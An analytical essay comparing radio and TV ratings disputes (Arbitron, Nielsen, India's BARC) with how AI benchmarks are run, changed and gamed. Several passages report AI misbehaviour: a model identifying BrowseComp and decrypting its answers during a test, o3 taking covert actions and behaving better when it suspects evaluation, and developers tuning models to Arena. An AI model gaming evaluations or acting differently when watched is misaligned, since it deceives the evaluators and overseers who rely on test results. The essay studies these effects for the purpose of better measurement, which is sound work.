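Diaries and meters measure different things. In *Written Testimony of Michael Skarzynski* (2009), Arbitron's chief executive told Congress that some people filled in the diary at the end of the week and put down their favourite stations whether or not they had listened. Diaries therefore favoured stations with devoted listeners, and a meter should lower the ratings of any such station. Sean Hannity's talk show on WABC in New York, whose audience was mostly white, lost almost 60% of its rating among people aged 25 to 54 under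 the meter. The meter came closer to measuring listening as a broadcasters' committee had defined it in the 1980s, which was any time a person can hear a radio, whether or not that person chose the station.

But stations with Black and Hispanic audiences had some of the largest falls. Flores (2009), in *Written Testimony of Frank Flores*, gave weekday ratings among adults aged 25 to 54 for two New York stations owned by his company, Spanish Broadcasting System:

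| Time of day | WSKQ, diary | WSKQ, meter | WPAT, diary | WPAT, meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6am–10am | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10am–3pm | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3pm–7pm | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 7pm–midnight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The diary figures are for spring and the meter figures for August to October, so the season may explain a little of the change. Flores said that the stations' advertising prices had dropped by 20–30% and that the company had cut more than a quarter of its staff, though he accepted that the recession had also hurt. In Los Angeles, 16 of 18 stations with minority audiences lost more than 30% of their ratings, compared with one of seven general-market stations, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Equitable Relief and Civil Penalties*, filed in 2012. Random variation alone would have raised the ratings of some of those stations.

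The stations formed the PPM Coalition and blamed the panels. The FCC's *Impact of Arbitron Audience Ratings Measurements on Radio Broadcasters* (2009) sets out their case. They said that only 5–6% of the panel came from mobile-only homes, although 19.3% of Hispanic and 18.3% of African-American households were mobile-only, compared with 12.9% of white ones. They also said that young minority listeners disliked carrying a visible meter, and that the panel was 66% smaller than the diary sample. California's lawyers later said the panel was about two-thirds the size of the diary sample, or about a third smaller. The stations' figure would make the margin of error about 1.7 times the diary sample's, and the lawyers' figure about 1.2 times, before allowing for the extra days of data each panel member provides.

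Arbitron had a good answer on mobile phones. Until 2009 its diary surveys had left out mobile-only homes, so the meter panels were less biased in this respect than the diaries they replaced. Its answer on race was weaker. Skarzynski showed that Black and Hispanic people made up at least their proper share of the panel in most of New York in October 2009. But a panel can have the right number of Hispanic members and still have too few young ones, or too few who live without a landline.

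Both sides were probably partly right. The meter removed an advantage that diaries had given to popular stations, and the panels probably missed some of those stations' listeners. Arbitron could have separated the two effects by asking one group of people to both keep a diary and carry a meter. Differences between their diaries and their meter readings would have come mostly from the instrument, and differences between their diaries and those of the ordinary diary sample mostly from recruitment.

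Some stations recovered. Two Houston stations with Black audiences dropped from first and third place to sixth and eighth, but by June 2008 they were first and second. Their owner, Radio One, had studied the minute-by-minute data and adjusted the programmes without changing the format. No one can tell from the ratings alone whether the stations became better or just better suited to the meter.

### How the radio dispute ended

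New York's attorney general sued Arbitron in October 2008 over the company's claims that the meter was fair and representative. Arbitron brought the meter's launch forward as the case went to court, according to MediaPost's *Arbitron Settles With NYS, NJ Attorneys General* (2009). It settled with New York and New Jersey in January 2009 and with Maryland in February, agreeing to recruit more mobile-only homes and to find panel members by address as well as telephone number. Good Jobs First records payments of $260,000 to New York State and $100,000 to groups representing minority broadcasters. According to Research Live (2009), New York could reopen its case if Arbitron was not accredited by 15 October 2009 and had also missed one of the agreed minimum standards.

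The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, opened an inquiry in May 2009. It had its own stake in the matter because it used Arbitron's market boundaries to decide how many stations one company could own. Arbitron replied that the FCC had no authority over ratings, and the FCC never settled the question. After a House committee intervened, Arbitron announced an agreement with the coalition in April 2010 (Arbitron, 2010). Arbitron agreed to send recruiters to people's doors, starting in areas with many Black and Hispanic residents; to use addresses to select homes in every metered market by the end of 2011; and to enlarge its sample of people aged 18 to 54 by about 10%. RBR reported that the coalition withdrew its petition and the FCC closed the inquiry.

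The agreement improved the panels, but it came three years after the first launch. By December 2009 stations and advertisers were trading on the meter's figures in 25 markets, two of which had MRC accreditation. Ivie's list for Congress shows that Arbitron had ended the diaries before accreditation in almost all the others. Skarzynski argued that radio would lose advertising if it waited, that audits across all the markets cost Arbitron around a million dollars or more, and that antitrust law stopped the MRC from blocking a launch. These arguments may justify launching early, but they don't justify ending the diaries so soon, because without diary figures a station that distrusted the meter had no recent figure to offer a buyer.

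### Nielsen's seven changes

Some of Nielsen's network customers also resisted its move to combined panel and device data. Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing* reported that in 2025 they pressed Nielsen to postpone the end of panel-only ratings. They had a good case, because keeping those ratings alongside the new ones would have helped to show how much of the later fall in viewing among people aged 25 to 54 came from the change in method.

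The corrections arrived on 31 August 2026, as listed in Rijo (2026), *Nielsen sets August 31 for seven changes to US TV ratings currency*:

| What Nielsen changed | How |
|---|---|
| Count of people watching together | More use of wrist-worn meters that pick up sound without a log-in |
| Estimates of household equipment | Correction for the age of survey data collected in 2024 |
| Model of who lives in each home | Less skew towards older residents |
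| Weighting | A new way of combining panel and device data |
| Spanish-speaking households | Estimates from two surveys instead of one source |
| Smart-television data | Adjustment for differences between the sources that smart televisions and Nielsen's panel can observe |
| One supplier's devices | Better grouping of devices into households |

Nielsen negotiated the timing with clients under the MRC's oversight, gave them preview data and warned that nobody should expect higher ratings. This was much better than Arbitron's launch. But when seven changes take effect on one day, outsiders can't tell which of them moved a rating. Seven separate dates would have broken the trend lines seven times, so one date was reasonable, provided that Nielsen also calculated and published the separate effect of each change.

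Networks had already sold much of the season's advertising by then. If a network guaranteed a rating of 2.0 and the new method measures the same audience as 1.9, the network owes the advertiser free spots to make up the missing 5%. If preview data arrives in time, both sides can allow for this when they negotiate.

### The streaming chart

The new equipment estimates had caused a public row in the spring. They came from the Advertising Research Foundation survey that Nielsen had adopted in February to meet the MRC's demands. Advanced Television's *Nielsen delays The Gauge after methodology adjustment* (2026) reported that the MRC had accredited the survey. The Gauge is Nielsen's monthly chart of how American television viewing divides among broadcast, cable and streaming.

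Such estimates can change the chart a lot. If streaming-only homes make up 40% of the country, other homes stream for 20% of their viewing, and all homes watch for equally long, streaming's share of viewing is 52%. If a new survey lowers the estimate of streaming-only homes to 30%, the share drops to 44%, even though nobody's viewing has changed.

Nielsen told clients to expect a "one-time shift", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Delayed Nielsen Data Will Show Traditional TV Back on Top for Now* (2026). It then delayed the February chart and went back to the old estimates after streaming companies questioned the figures. Unreleased data had put streaming's share of TV viewing at 41.9%, according to PPC Land's *Nielsen's Gauge delay sparks market integrity row* (2026). The chart published in August, the last before the planned correction, put it at 48.5%, according to MediaPost's *Streaming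 Climbs To 48.5%, Says Last Lame Duck Edition Of Nielsen's 'Gauge'* (2026). The method explains only part of the gap, because the two figures cover different months and the Super Bowl lifts broadcast viewing in February.

The Video Advertising Bureau called the reversal "indefensible". Nielsen replied that its paid reports already used the new estimates and that the advertising industry did not use the Gauge, according to TheWrap's *The Fight Over Nielsen's Gauge Measurement Changes Goes Beyond Frustrated Streamers* (2026). The second claim was too strong. Netflix had quoted its Gauge share to investors since 2022, and YouTube had used the Gauge to make its case for television advertising budgets, as PPC Land's *Nielsen's Gauge suppression fight is really about who controls TV money* pointed out.

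Nielsen had a fair reason to hesitate, because a sudden break in a monthly series misleads people who read it as a trend. The analyst Ed Papazian, commenting on MediaPost's *Nielsen move along nothing to see here* (2026), thought Nielsen should have recalculated the earlier months before it switched. Until those figures were ready, Nielsen could have published both versions of the chart. Instead, while networks were selling the next season, the public saw only the version that clients knew Nielsen was replacing.

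### AI scores and their set-up

Ratings companies change their methods every few years. In AI, the method can differ from one test to the next, because a score depends on both the model and the software around it. This software, often called a scaffold, gives the model access to files, lets it run commands and controls when it stops. When OpenAI introduced the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it noted that GPT-4 had solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the tasks in a related benchmark, depending on the scaffold.

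Scores also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and 70.3% on a slightly smaller set of tasks when it made many parallel attempts and a second model chose among them. The test machines can also affect the result. Anthropic found in 2026 that giving them more memory and processing power changed scores on another coding benchmark by as much as 6 points, more than the sampling margin on 500 tasks.

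These differences resemble the one between diaries and meters. A score from a single low-cost attempt is useful to a customer with a small budget. A generous set-up is better for a safety evaluator, who wants to know the most that a determined user could get out of the model. Both scores are valid, but it is wrong to compare one developer's result from a generous set-up with another's from a single attempt. A published score should therefore come with the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

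Arena has changed its calculation more openly than most. In December 2023 it replaced the running Elo calculation, in which the order of votes affects the result, with a statistical model that fits all the votes together. In August 2024 it added "style control", which estimates how much longer answers and heavier formatting help a model win, and removes that advantage. Small models such as GPT-4o mini dropped, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena offered this as an alternative ranking for months before making it the default in 2025, so developers and users could see which models gained or lost.

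Whether style control removes a bias is partly a matter of opinion, because a long answer with neat headings fools some users but is easier for others to read. The radio industry had defined listening before it began using meters, but people haven't agreed on what a vote for a chatbot should measure.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, each with tests that check whether a model has fixed it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's engineers had examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that was not in the problem description. OpenAI also found that leading models, including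 its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly without having seen the answers might still score only about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. By then, a further gain might have come from memorized answers as easily as from skill. OpenAI had picked the problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362, which probably have fewer faults.

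The evidence for retiring the benchmark was strong, but OpenAI, which announced it, had a stake in the decision. It had helped to create the benchmark and competed on it, and Anthropic held the top score. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It had at least reported GPT-5.2's scores on both, which were 80.0% on the old benchmark and 55.6% on the new one. Because both scores are for the same model, readers can tell that the 24-point drop came from the change of test, but one model's scores can't show whether the switch favours some developers over others.

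### A procedure for change

The MRC's standards already contain much of what a good procedure should include. A ratings company must tell subscribers in advance about any change that could have a significant effect, and estimate the size of that effect. The MRC's voluntary code adds an audit before launch, and under it a company replacing a currency should seriously consider keeping the old product until the new one is accredited.

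Advance notice is harder in AI because a developer that knows the new questions can train on them. An evaluator can prevent this by announcing the date, the scoring rule and the kind of task while keeping the questions secret. A month's notice probably gives developers enough time to object to the rules, and it is shorter than the two months that typically pass between a leading developer's releases.

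Running both methods in parallel is easier in AI than in broadcasting. Arbitron would have needed to maintain a diary sample and a meter panel in each city. Nobody can meter last year's listeners, but an evaluator can still run older models on a new test. At $2 per attempt, running 20 models once on each of 500 tasks costs $20,000. METR did something similar in January 2026, when it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated its estimates of how long a job each of 14 models could complete. Under the new method, that length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days under the old one. Retesting only works while old models remain available, so developers should have to keep them accessible to evaluators after withdrawing them from sale.

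The evaluator should then publish every model's score under both methods before it adopts the new one, because an average can hide large losses. If ten models each gain 2 points and two lose 10, the average stays the same, but the two that lost points may share a language, a size or a developer, which would be worth investigating. Publishing the effects this way would have revealed the fall at minority-audience radio stations before the launch instead of after it.

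Outside review is the step most likely to be too slow. In Houston, the MRC granted Arbitron accreditation eleven months after reviewing the audit. In that time, a leading AI developer might release five models. A standing group of reviewers with access to the raw results could check a benchmark in two or three weeks, because the evaluator can give them every task and answer. Developers should be able to comment but not vote. The reviewers should also be able to let a change go ahead with a warning attached, since continuing to use a benchmark that models have outgrown also does harm.

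When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its main index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, though no model had gotten worse. Each score should carry a version number, and charts should connect scores from different versions only where the evaluator has recalculated the older results. A contract, safety policy or law that relies on a score should name the version and state in advance how to convert the score if the method changes. Otherwise a developer could see its results under both versions and choose the more favorable one.

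Some faults can't wait for this procedure. If the answers leak or the tests reject correct work, the evaluator should publish a warning the same day and stop issuing new scores, even if it has no replacement. The old results should stay public with the warning attached, so that people can check decisions already based on them.

Safety thresholds need a further rule for the period when both methods are running. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that completes at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model scores 46% under the old method and 55% under the new one. The developer should treat the model as over the threshold until the reviewers decide which result is sounder. This will sometimes delay a safe model for a few weeks, but that does less harm than releasing a dangerous one.

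## How measured parties game a measurement

Networks can raise their ratings by making better programmes, and AI developers can raise their scores by training better models. They game the measurement when they raise the number without a matching improvement in what it is supposed to measure. A company can save its best effort for the measurement period, tamper with the sample, publish only its best results, or fit its product to the test. Only tampering is plainly fraud, and companies often regard the other methods as ordinary competition, which makes them harder to stop.

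### Saving the best for the test

For decades Nielsen measured most local American television with paper diaries, which it sent out in November, February, May and July. These four-week periods are called sweeps, and stations used the results to set advertising prices for the following months. Because everyone knew the dates in advance, networks saved big films and season finales for the sweeps, and local stations ran contests and alarming investigations on the evening news.

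Suppose a station has a rating of 6.0 in the 16 sweeps weeks and 5.0 in the other 36. Its average for the year is

(16 × 6.0 + 36 × 5.0) ÷ 52 ≈ 5.3

An advertiser who pays for a 6.0 rating all year pays about 13% too much, even if Nielsen measured every sweeps week perfectly, because those 16 weeks are not typical of the year.

In 1965 the Federal Trade Commission told broadcasters not to run special contests or unusual programmes designed to raise audiences only during a survey. The rule was hard to apply, because a good film shown in a survey month such as November also serves viewers. Measuring all year works better, since a station can't run special programmes every week. Nielsen retired its last television diaries in 2018, and the survey periods, known as sweeps, have mattered less since.

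AI developers also know when evaluators and early users are judging a new model, so they could run it with ample computing power during that period and then switch to a cheaper set-up. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a newly launched model to stay available for at least 30 days. That stops a developer from withdrawing it at once, but only a later test could show whether it still performs as well as it did at launch.

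### Bribing the panel

In India, the Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC) produces the main television ratings. Broadcasters own 60% of it, and bodies representing advertisers and agencies own the rest. Its panel homes use people meters, according to Business Standard's *Broadcasters want Barc ratings back* (2026). The meters record who is watching, but not whether anyone paid those viewers to watch.

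In October 2020 BARC complained to the Mumbai police through Hansa Research, a contractor that dealt with its panel homes. According to Scroll, the complaint alleged that some channels had bribed households to watch them. Police put the payments at roughly 400–500 rupees a month. The scheme would have required someone to find out which homes had meters and persuade them to leave the set on the right channel. BARC would then have scaled up their viewing as if thousands of similar homes had made the same choice.

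If a city has 2,000 metered homes and 1% of them watch a small news channel, the channel has 20 homes on the panel. Bribing another 20 would double its rating for at most 10,000 rupees a month, about $135 at the time. Doubling the size of the panel would double the price of the fraud, which would still be trivial. The main protection against bribery is keeping the addresses secret. A document published by the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India, TRAI (2024), lists poor confidentiality of panel households and missing audits among the faults of the system India had before BARC.

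BARC stopped publishing ratings for individual news channels that October and resumed in March 2022, with four-week averages instead of weekly figures. Averaging makes brief manipulation less useful but does little about households that take bribes every month.

Police arrested more than 12 people, including the head of distribution at Republic TV and the owners of two other channels. A later charge sheet alleged that Republic's editor, Arnab Goswami, and a former chief executive of BARC had tampered with ratings together. Republic denied wrongdoing, and the Enforcement Directorate, a federal agency that investigates money laundering, found no evidence against Republic. A court let the police withdraw the case in March 2024. The prosecutor said that witnesses had contradicted one another and that nobody who felt cheated had come forward, according to ThePrint's *Court allows Mumbai police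 to withdraw `fake TRP' case* (TRP means television rating point).

The withdrawal leaves open whether anyone bribed the homes, but it shows how poorly a criminal trial suits this sort of accusation. An advertiser that overpaid because of 20 homes would probably never know, since the extra viewing would look like a popular month or ordinary sampling error. If the allegation about the former chief executive had been true, keeping the panel homes secret would not have helped, because the people who run a panel know which homes are in it.

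Indian channels could also inflate their ratings without bribing anyone, by paying cable operators to make their channel the "landing page", the first one to appear when a viewer switched on the set-top box. Homes that were about to watch something else would then count toward the channel's audience. India's March 2026 ratings policy excludes this viewing.

The policy also requires quarterly internal audits and a published independent audit every year. ThePrint reports that the panel must grow to 80,000 homes and eventually to 120,000. In May the Ministry of Information & Broadcasting (2026) ordered that at least 33% of directors be independent, with no links to broadcasters, advertisers or agencies. The audits and independent directors are more useful against tampering than the larger panel, because they make it harder for an insider to help a favoured channel.

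These rules also gave the ministry considerable power. It had already suspended news-channel ratings, and in June exchange4media's *MIB directs BARC to stop charging news broadcasters during TRP blackout period* (2026) reported that the suspension would last another four weeks. In July the ministry ordered BARC to stop publishing ratings for every kind of channel until it renewed its licence under the new policy, which left advertisers with no new ratings. In September, with the festival season approaching, broadcasters asked for the ratings to resume. The ministry was still examining the matter at the start of October, according to Hindustan Times' *BARC ratings suspension* (2026).

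Arena ranks AI models by its users' votes, and users need no special equipment to take part. It hides the models' names until a user has voted, but someone who wants to help one developer can ask a model who made it, or learn to recognise its style, and then vote for that developer's models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two filters that make this harder. Since July 2025 Arena has used a stronger filter to remove conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity. These conversations account for less than 4% of votes. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. Someone who votes honestly most of the time could probably still cast some dishonest votes without being detected.

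### Twenty-seven versions of Llama 4

Choosing which results to publish requires no tampering. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how much developers did this on Arena. They combined public records with battles they had collected from the site and prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Their data covered two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

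Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They say they started investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer battles than its rivals. Their interest in the result is a reason to check their claims carefully, though much of the evidence does not depend on their interpretation.

Their best-known finding is that Meta tested 27 anonymous models on Arena in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested ten between January and March. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. A developer could see the results, publish a score for the version it preferred and leave the others unpublished.

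Private tests also give developers data. A developer that runs a model on its own servers sees every prompt that Arena's users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the busiest model from Reka, a small developer. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names.

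To find out how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with another AI model as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
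|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became better at answering what Arena's users ask, with a relative gain of 112% in its win rate, while its general-knowledge score fell slightly. Repeated questions may explain part of the advantage in practice, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, the following month.

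### What the best of 27 is worth

If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, each score would equal the same true value plus a random error, because a different set of users voted on each one. Assume the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error, s.

The best score stays below a given level only if all 27 do. If Φ(z) is the chance that one score falls less than z standard errors above the true value, the chance that all of them do is Φ(z)²⁷. This equals one half when Φ(z) is about 0.975, or z about 1.95. So half the time, the best score is at least 1.95 standard errors too high. The average is slightly higher:

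expected best score ≈ true score + 2.0 × s

The gain in points therefore depends on s, which shrinks as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so s was about 11. Picking the best of 27 scores that noisy would add about 22 points on average.

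LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference between them. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer allowed to choose between the copies could still have published the luckier score.

Arena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. In its simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes added about 11 points. The highest score among 50 equally good variants should be about 2.25 standard errors too high, so Arena's figure implies a standard error of about 5 points. At that standard error, testing 27 variants would add about 10 points. After 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current rules, the standard error would be √3 times as large, and testing 27 variants would add about 17 points.

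*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives higher and inconsistent figures. It puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points in one passage, and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another. Arena objects in its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. By the same formula, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of about 27 points. Voting noise would not normally produce a spread that large, so the variants would have to differ in quality.

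The variants' true scores usually do differ, and the two sides disagree most about this case. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and s is 6, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(15² + 6²), or about 16. The best of 27 variants will then score about 32 points above the average variant. About 4 or 5 of those points are luck, and the rest reflect a model that Arena's users do prefer. Arena says that a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model.

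This is a fair defence of testing but a weaker defence of the ranking. The developer has chosen the variant that Arena's users like best, and people who use models for other work may prefer a different one. A rival that submits only one model gets neither the 28 points nor the benefit of luck. Arena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January and that any developer could test as many models as its system could handle, but that policy still favours a company that can afford to make 27 versions.

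Arena also denied having an unstated policy, pointing to rules published in March 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran it. Those rules limited the public ranking to publicly available models. Arena conceded that a future version should say explicitly that every developer could test several variants. Arena and the researchers also disagreed about the share of open models, mostly because they labeled models differently. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting 8.8%. The researchers' paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%.

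### What Arena changed

Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until the model has received "enough" new votes. If Arena adds these to the old votes, a score that luck raised by 10 points over the first 3,000 votes would be expected to be 5 points too high after 3,000 more, and the error would keep shrinking as votes came in. But launch-day news stories are likely to use the early score. Arena had originally promised to require 2,000 new votes whenever a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule is stricter in that it covers any number of private tests, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

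Arena now lists the models it retires and gives more weight to battles involving models that appear less often. Since July 2025 it has also limited how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. These changes address several of the paper's complaints about data and sampling.

Arena has not adopted the two recommendations that would do most to reduce selective disclosure: publishing every private score and limiting the number of private tests, for example to three at a time. Its current policy sets no numerical limit on private tests, sends the results only to the developer, and lets the developer withdraw a model during testing. According to LMArena, Arena had run more than 300 private tests by its second anniversary, compared with tests of just over 400 public models. Arena could lose customers for its private evaluations if it published all the results.

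Meta's most criticised decision was to submit one version of Llama 4 to Arena and release another to the public. The Arena version, a chatty model tuned for conversation, reached second place. The Decoder reports that Meta later acknowledged optimising it for the benchmark. When Arena tested the public version, it came 32nd.

A developer that wants an early score for an unreleased model must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena will remove the model if it finds that the released version differs. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's style. The current version no longer mentions this.

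### Training on the answers

A developer can fit a model to a test without meaning to. Models learn from enormous collections of web pages, and benchmark questions spread across the web once someone publishes them. This is called contamination. If a share c of the questions has leaked, and the model gets all of those right from memory, its score is

c + (1 − c) × its score on unseen questions

A model that can solve 60% of unseen questions will score 70% if a quarter of the test has leaked. It may then beat a model that solves 68% and saw none of the leaked questions.

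Evaluators can detect some cases in which a model has trained on test questions. One method is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Wrong options are hard to guess, so a model that reproduces one has probably seen the question. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly filled in the missing option for 57% of the MMLU questions it was given. It also cites audits in which more than 45% of the questions in some question-answering benchmarks appeared in material similar to training data.

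Comparing results on old and new questions is more direct. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out. In 2025 its researchers found strong signs that models had already seen the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Several models did noticeably better on that exam than expected from their results on new competitions.

Deliberate cheating is harder to detect because a developer can rewrite the questions before training on them, so that a search for the original wording finds nothing. Wohnig and colleagues mention allegations that Meta did this with Llama 4, which Meta denied. A developer can also write thousands of new exercises in the style of a benchmark, which breaks no rule and may make the model more useful. The warning sign is a large gain on that benchmark with little or no gain on similar tests.

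Models with web access can look for answers during a test instead of memorising them beforehand. In 2026 Anthropic described two cases of this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. In both, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that the question came from an evaluation, identified the benchmark, and, without being told to cheat, found the code for decrypting the answers and decrypted them.

### Recognising the test

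A model that recognises a test can also spoil it by behaving better than usual. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would identify the evaluation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Gemini's rate was well above the 50% expected from guessing, and models have improved since.

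Recognizing a safety test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the model's reasoning also included more statements that it might be in a test, and covert actions became more common when the researchers removed those statements. At least part of the improvement may therefore have depended on the model recognizing that it was being tested.

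Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of certain situations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The evaluator will observe harm in only 1% of tests. Running more tests won't correct the error, because the model will recognise most of those too.

By early 2026, models' tendency to identify tests was affecting what evaluators were willing to conclude. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model said it was being tested so often that Apollo thought more tests of the same kind would reveal little about how it behaved elsewhere.

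A model can game a test without its developer intending it. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions when they detected a laboratory test, whereas a model can pick up a similar habit because training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. AI evaluators can similarly build tests from records of real use, though this lets outsiders see material that users may have thought was private. Evaluators can also suppress the internal signals a model uses to recognise a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Outsiders need access to a model's internals to repeat that experiment.

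### Defences and what they hide

Most defences against gaming work by hiding something from the measured party, and they usually hide it from everybody else as well.

| Defence | What it makes harder | What the public can't see | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret panel or held-out test set | Bribing homes; training on the questions | Who is in the panel, or what the test asks | Insiders who leak; developers who record the questions during a test |
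| Registration of every attempt | Publishing only the best result | Possibly the names of unreleased models, for a time | Practice on similar tests inside the company |
| Random re-tests | Special effort during the test; swapping models | The dates and the accounts used | Models that recognise any test |
| Rotating tasks | Memorising old questions | Current questions, until the evaluator retires them | Training on the general style of the test |
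| Penalties | Any gaming that someone can prove | Sometimes the evidence | Gaming that nobody detects |

Of the defenses against gaming, secrecy reduces openness the most. Wohnig and colleagues warn that a private benchmark gives its curator sole authority over which questions to ask and how to score them. They describe two equally good models that each solve half of a large set of tasks. A curator who keeps only the tasks that the first model solves and the second fails will report 100% for the first and 0% for the second. Anyone who could read the questions and both models' earlier answers would see that the tasks had been chosen to favor the first model.

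A held-out test set is also harder to keep secret than a ratings panel. A ratings company can measure a home for years without telling any network where it is, but an evaluator has to send its questions to the model, usually on the developer's own servers, where the developer could save them. The developer may promise not to, as OpenAI did verbally with FrontierMath. The evaluator could instead run the model on sealed machines, but the developer would then have to trust the evaluator with its most valuable property.

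Rotating the questions is a better compromise. If an evaluator replaces a quarter of its questions in each round and publishes the retired ones, every question stays secret for four rounds and then becomes open to criticism. Wohnig and colleagues also propose that evaluators publish a digital fingerprint of each question and answer before the test, so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered them. They are promoting their own platform, PeerBench, but other evaluators could use the same method. Writing good new questions is expensive, and some old ones must remain in each round so that scores stay comparable.

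Registration is probably the best defence against selective disclosure. In 2005, many medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered before starting them. An AI evaluator could similarly record each private test, but protect the developer's plans by withholding the results until the developer releases a model from that family. Even publishing only the number of variants tested would help. A reader who knew that a score was the best of 27, with a standard error of 6 points, could subtract 12 points to allow for luck if the variants were about equally good.

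But registration covers only tests that go through the evaluator. The 500 Arena prompts that Singh and colleagues used are public, and results on them have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own rankings. A developer can privately test a thousand variants on them, then submit one to Arena and truthfully register a single attempt.

Random re-tests are inexpensive and require very little secrecy. The evaluator buys access through an ordinary account and repeats the test at a time the developer doesn't know. With 500 tasks, a fall from 80% to 75% would be just under two standard errors, so one re-test would catch a large change but could easily miss a small one. Re-testing several times a year and comparing results task by task would help. For AI evaluators, re-tests and a public count of attempts look like the best first steps, because neither requires keeping the test itself secret.

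If a developer earns $1 million by gaming a measurement and keeps the money even when caught, and the evaluator catches one case in ten, the penalty must exceed $10 million to deter it. Arena's main sanction is to remove a model until it can be tested again, which does little harm to a developer once the launch publicity is over. India's new policy allows a ratings company to be suspended or lose its registration, but these penalties don't punish a channel that bribes the company's panel.

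Heavy penalties also need strong evidence, and that evidence may be what the evaluator is keeping secret. A channel accused of bribing homes will want to know which ones, and a developer accused of training on secret questions will want to see them. The accused can't defend itself if the evaluator refuses, but an evaluator that agrees may have to replace part of the panel or the test. A neutral arbitrator, like the one in Tarn's case, could examine the evidence in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the arbitrator too.

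## How measured parties discredit a measurement they dislike

A company that can't improve its score on a measurement can try to discredit the measurement instead. It can stop subscribing, sue the measurer, pay for a public campaign, promote a rival measurement, or never mention the result. These tactics can ruin a careful measurer, but they can also force a careless one to improve, so an attack with a selfish motive may still be justified. For example, the campaign that News Corporation paid for in 2004 was self-serving but partly right.

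### The Boston boycott

Nielsen launched its first local people meters in Boston in 2001. The MRC audited them and refused accreditation, and most of the city's broadcasters declined to use the ratings. CBS News' *Battle Of The Network Ratings* reports that the major network affiliates stayed away for more than a year to force improvements. Nielsen made the changes the MRC wanted and won accreditation in autumn 2002, about nine months after the first audit.

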